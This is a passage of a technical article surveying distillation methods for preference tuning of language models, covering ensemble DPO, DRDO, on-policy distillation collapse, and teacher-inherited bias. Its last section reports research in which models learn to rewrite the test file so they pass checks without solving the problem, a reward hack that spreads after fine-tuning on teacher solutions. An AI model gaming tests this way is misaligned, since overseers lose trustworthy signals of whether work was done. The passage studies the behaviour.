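To guard against a bad teacher, Fisch and colleagues also propose using a family of reward models. The policy should maximize its improvement over the starting policy, as scored by the model that rates that improvement lowest, minus the usual KL penalty. This pessimism depends on how much the models disagree, whereas the pessimism described earlier depends on how often the data cover a response. The family has to include at least one good model, but if the models vary too much, any change will score badly under at least one of them and the policy will barely move.

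Their training loss for this method is

smallest distillation loss among the reward models + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

They derive it from a theorem that the pessimistic solution is the policy closest to the starting policy among those that are optimal for a single reward model in the family. The proof swaps a maximum and a minimum, which is valid only if the family includes every weighted average of its members, and a family of five separate models doesn't. Suppose a policy produces a long and a short response equally often, one reward model scores the long response a point higher, and another scores the short one a point higher. Any change lowers the average reward under one of the models, so the pessimistic choice is to leave the policy unchanged. Training can instead move the policy close to the optimum for either model, with only the small KL term pulling it back. The method is therefore closer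 to choosing one of the teachers than to guarding against the worst of them.

### A test with biased preferences

The main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. Fisch and colleagues first trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences and relabelled all the pairs with it, so that they knew the true reward. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs. They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. On each set they trained policies based on PaLM 2-XS with DPO, IPO and several new methods:

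- Distilled DPO trains one reward model on the biased set and matches its scores.
- Pessimistic distilled DPO adds the KL term to the same loss.
- Ensemble DPO uses five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary wins 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time.
- Pessimistic DPO keeps the hard labels and adds only the KL term.

Every method improved on the starting policy at every level of bias. When the longer summary was preferred in at most half of the pairs, all three distillation methods achieved significantly higher true reward than DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and ensemble DPO generally did best. When the longer summary was preferred in more than 60% of the pairs, distillation from a single reward model did best and again beat DPO and IPO. Pessimistic DPO did no better than the distillation methods, so the KL term alone does not explain the gains from distillation.

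IPO is a particularly useful comparison because it also has a squared loss and a finite target. Distilled DPO differs in that its targets vary between pairs and its teacher can reverse a label that conflicts with the rest of the data. One or both of these differences must account for the gain, because a simple cap on margins cannot explain it. The test did not include cDPO, and it measured true reward at the selected checkpoint, not as the policy moved further from its starting point.

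The ensemble's success depended on its design. On data that favoured short summaries, the policy usually matched the reward models trained to favour long ones, and vice versa. Fisch and colleagues could build such models because they knew length was the source of the bias. Correcting for it also reduces the amount of training data. If the longer summary wins only 6,000 of 30,000 pairs, a subset in which the longer summary wins 80% of the time can hold at most 7,500 pairs. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single training run brought no gain, probably because such checkpoints share most of their errors.

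Distillation helped little without an artificial bias. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, ensemble DPO beat the starting policy in 65.8% of comparisons, distilled DPO in 65.6% and ordinary DPO in 64.2%. In a direct comparison, distilled and ordinary DPO each won 48.2% of the time.

### Distillation when judges are uncertain

Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, combine a teacher's scores with the original labels. They are concerned with near ties, which are common: in about 17% of the pairs they examined in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI, the two responses had equal scores. Their method, direct reward distillation and policy optimization (DRDO), minimizes the sum of two terms:

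[r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − (r̂_w − r̂_l)]²
−α · (1 − p_w)^γ · log[π(y_w | x) / (1 − π(y_l | x))]

The first term trains the difference in r̂ to match the teacher's reward difference, as before. But r̂ comes from an extra output layer on the student, not from its response probabilities, so this term affects what the student writes only through features that both outputs share. The second term trains the policy on the recorded winner. Its weight includes the factor (1 − p_w)^γ, where p_w is the student's current confidence that the winner is better. With γ = 2, this factor falls from 0.25 at 50% confidence to 0.01 at 90%.

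The second term has the opposite effect to a soft label. If judges split almost evenly, a soft label stops the policy near a tie, while DRDO keeps training it towards the recorded winner until it is confident. For long responses, π(y_l | x) is so small that the denominator is practically 1, so the term as written amounts to imitating the winners, with more weight on those the student does not yet favour.

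Nath and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on Reddit summaries and tested it on news articles. They used three training sets, which were the full data, about 10,000 pairs where the judges were confident and the responses clearly different, and about 10,000 pairs where the judges were unsure and the responses similar. GPT-4o compared the summaries of 1,000 articles, and the table shows how often it preferred DRDO's.

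| Training pairs | Against ensemble DPO | Against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| Confident judges, different responses | 80.9% | 79.1% |
| Unsure judges, similar responses | 79.0% | 79.8% |

DRDO's lead is large, but it is no larger on the uncertain pairs that motivated the method. The lead also looks smaller when the methods are compared against human-written summaries, which beat DRDO's in 52.8% of comparisons and DPO's in 58.5%. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, DRDO beat DPO 61.6% of the time.

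In an ablation on 40 prompts, full DRDO beat a version without distillation 85% to 15%, and a version without the preference term 90% to 10%. This suggests that the teacher's scores help, although the sample is small. In another test on UltraFeedback, the teacher judged the responses, so a policy that exploited the teacher's errors would have scored well.

### What the student inherits

An accurate teacher adds information about how strong each preference is and removes some of the noise in single judgments. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that distilling reward differences can converge faster than DPO because it avoids the randomness of sampled labels. The proof concerns convergence to the optimal policy for the given reward, and that policy is only as good as the reward.

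Suppose two responses are equally good and judges split evenly between them, but the teacher gives the longer one a 0.8 probability of being preferred. The table shows what a student learns if it matches each target exactly. The last column shows how much tuning at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the longer response.

| Target for the longer response | Margin | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' true split, 50% | 0 | 1 |
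| Teacher's probability, 80% | 1.39 | about 1 million |
| Teacher's probability smoothed with ε = 0.1, 74% | 1.05 | about 35,000 |
| Teacher's scores divided by 2, 67% | 0.69 | about 1,000 |

Softening the teacher's target weakens the bias but never removes it. Smoothing also weakens the teacher's correct preferences. Dividing the teacher's scores by 2 has the same effect as doubling β.

With enough data, the judges' hard labels would do better here than the teacher's soft labels. In 100 comparisons of equally good responses, the longer one would usually win between 40 and 60 times. A single margin fitted to all 100 comparisons would fall within about 0.4 of zero, and more comparisons would bring it closer. The teacher makes the same error on every pair, so adding pairs does not average it out. If the judges also prefer longer responses, the teacher probably learned the bias from them, and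 neither source of labels corrects it.

A teacher can also fail to soften the labels at all. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) analyses a teacher that reproduces its training labels exactly but predicts well on new examples. A student trained only on the teacher's outputs for those training examples is learning from the original hard labels, and in the case analysed its error does not fall to zero as the data grow. The remedy is cross-fitting, which splits the data and takes each example's target from a teacher trained on the other parts.

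The same precaution would make sense for preference data. In the experiment with biased summaries, the reward model trained for the equivalent of six passes over 30,000 pairs. If it then serves as the teacher on those same pairs, its margins may reflect memorized labels as well as real differences in quality. Smoothing the teacher's training labels would limit those margins, but it can erase some of the detail that a student should learn.

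### Collapse in on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation skips preference pairs altogether. The student writes its own responses, and the teacher supplies a probability for every token in them. Developers of large models such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 have adopted the method. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, show that it is a form of reinforcement learning in which the teacher's log-probability is the reward. Each token gets the advantage

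log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

Training makes tokens with a higher advantage more likely relative to the others. The targets are as detailed as soft targets can be because they reflect the teacher's probability for each token, not just a single preference.

Cui and colleagues compared a run that worked with one that collapsed. In the first, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made by applying reinforcement learning to the same model used as the student. In the second, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no instruction tuning. The table shows results on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Responses were cut off at 16,384 tokens in the first run and 8,192 in the second.

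| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cut off | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after training | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

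The second student's accuracy rose slightly, but almost all of its responses hit the limit. Its training loss converged as smoothly as the first student's, so monitoring the loss would not have revealed the problem.

To find the cause, Cui and colleagues took responses that each student had written before training and sorted them into ten groups by average advantage. With the JustRL teacher, responses with a higher advantage were more often correct and tended to be shorter. With Qwen3-4B, the top group contained almost no correct answers and had the most overlong and repetitive text. One response in that group repeated a short fragment 2,043 times. Qwen3-4B rarely writes such text, but it gave the student's repetitive text high scores, and training made such text common. Teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters failed in a similar way.

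The formula suggests that a long loop can have a higher average advantage than a sensible attempt at a solution merely because the student and teacher make nearly the same predictions about how the loop continues. Averaged over the student's own tokens, the advantage equals minus the KL divergence between student and teacher, so ordinary text scores below zero. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.3, the advantage is −0.51. Once a response has entered a loop, both models give the next token a probability close to 1. If the student gives it 0.98 and the teacher gives it 0.99, the advantage is +0.01.

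Two remedies helped, and neither changed the teacher:

- Masking excludes responses that reach the length limit from the loss. With the Qwen3-4B teacher, only about 10% of the responses still contributed to training, yet average accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. The gain was 2.6 points with the 30-billion-parameter teacher and 0.5 points with the 8-billion-parameter one.
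- A warm start uses a student that has already been through supervised fine-tuning and rarely writes repetitive text. It avoided the collapse from the beginning and reached 16.4%, though part of this advantage comes from starting with a better student.

Cui and colleagues came closest to testing softness in a small pilot that varied the temperature of the teacher's probabilities. Intermediate temperatures gave the best results, but each was run only once. The pilot also used a teacher from one of the successful settings, so it cannot show whether a softer teacher would have prevented the collapse. A higher temperature would probably not reverse the preference for loops, because it flattens the teacher's probabilities regardless of which continuations are useful. All the experiments used small student models and mathematics problems.

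### Reward hacks in teacher-written solutions

A teacher can also pass on bad behaviour without supplying any probabilities. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment in which a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test that checks it. The training reward is for passing the test, while the true reward is for a correct expression, so a model that rewrites the test can earn the training reward without solving the problem.

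OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini wrote without being told to cheat. The researchers fine-tuned several open models on the solutions, then trained the models by reinforcement learning with the test result as the reward.

Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. With it, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B also learned to hack, reaching rates of 80% to 90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 96% of its responses. Llama 3.1 8B remained near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. The behaviour also spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% originally to 38% after both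 stages of training.

Khalifa and colleagues then varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 solutions. Three smaller models began hacking earlier when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. They also removed every hack from the original solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, more than under any other remedy they tried. Instructions not to edit the tests also suppressed hacking, but the stricter version reduced the true success rate to zero.

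This is distillation with hard targets, because the students were trained on o4-mini's finished solutions rather than its probabilities. The experiment therefore tests the effect of what a teacher writes, not the effect of soft targets. Soft targets would probably not solve the problem, since a student that matched o4-mini's probabilities perfectly would still hack in about one of every 80 passing solutions, and reinforcement learning could amplify those hacks too. Removing the hacks worked because Khalifa and colleagues could check every solution against the true reward, which is rarely possible for open-ended responses.
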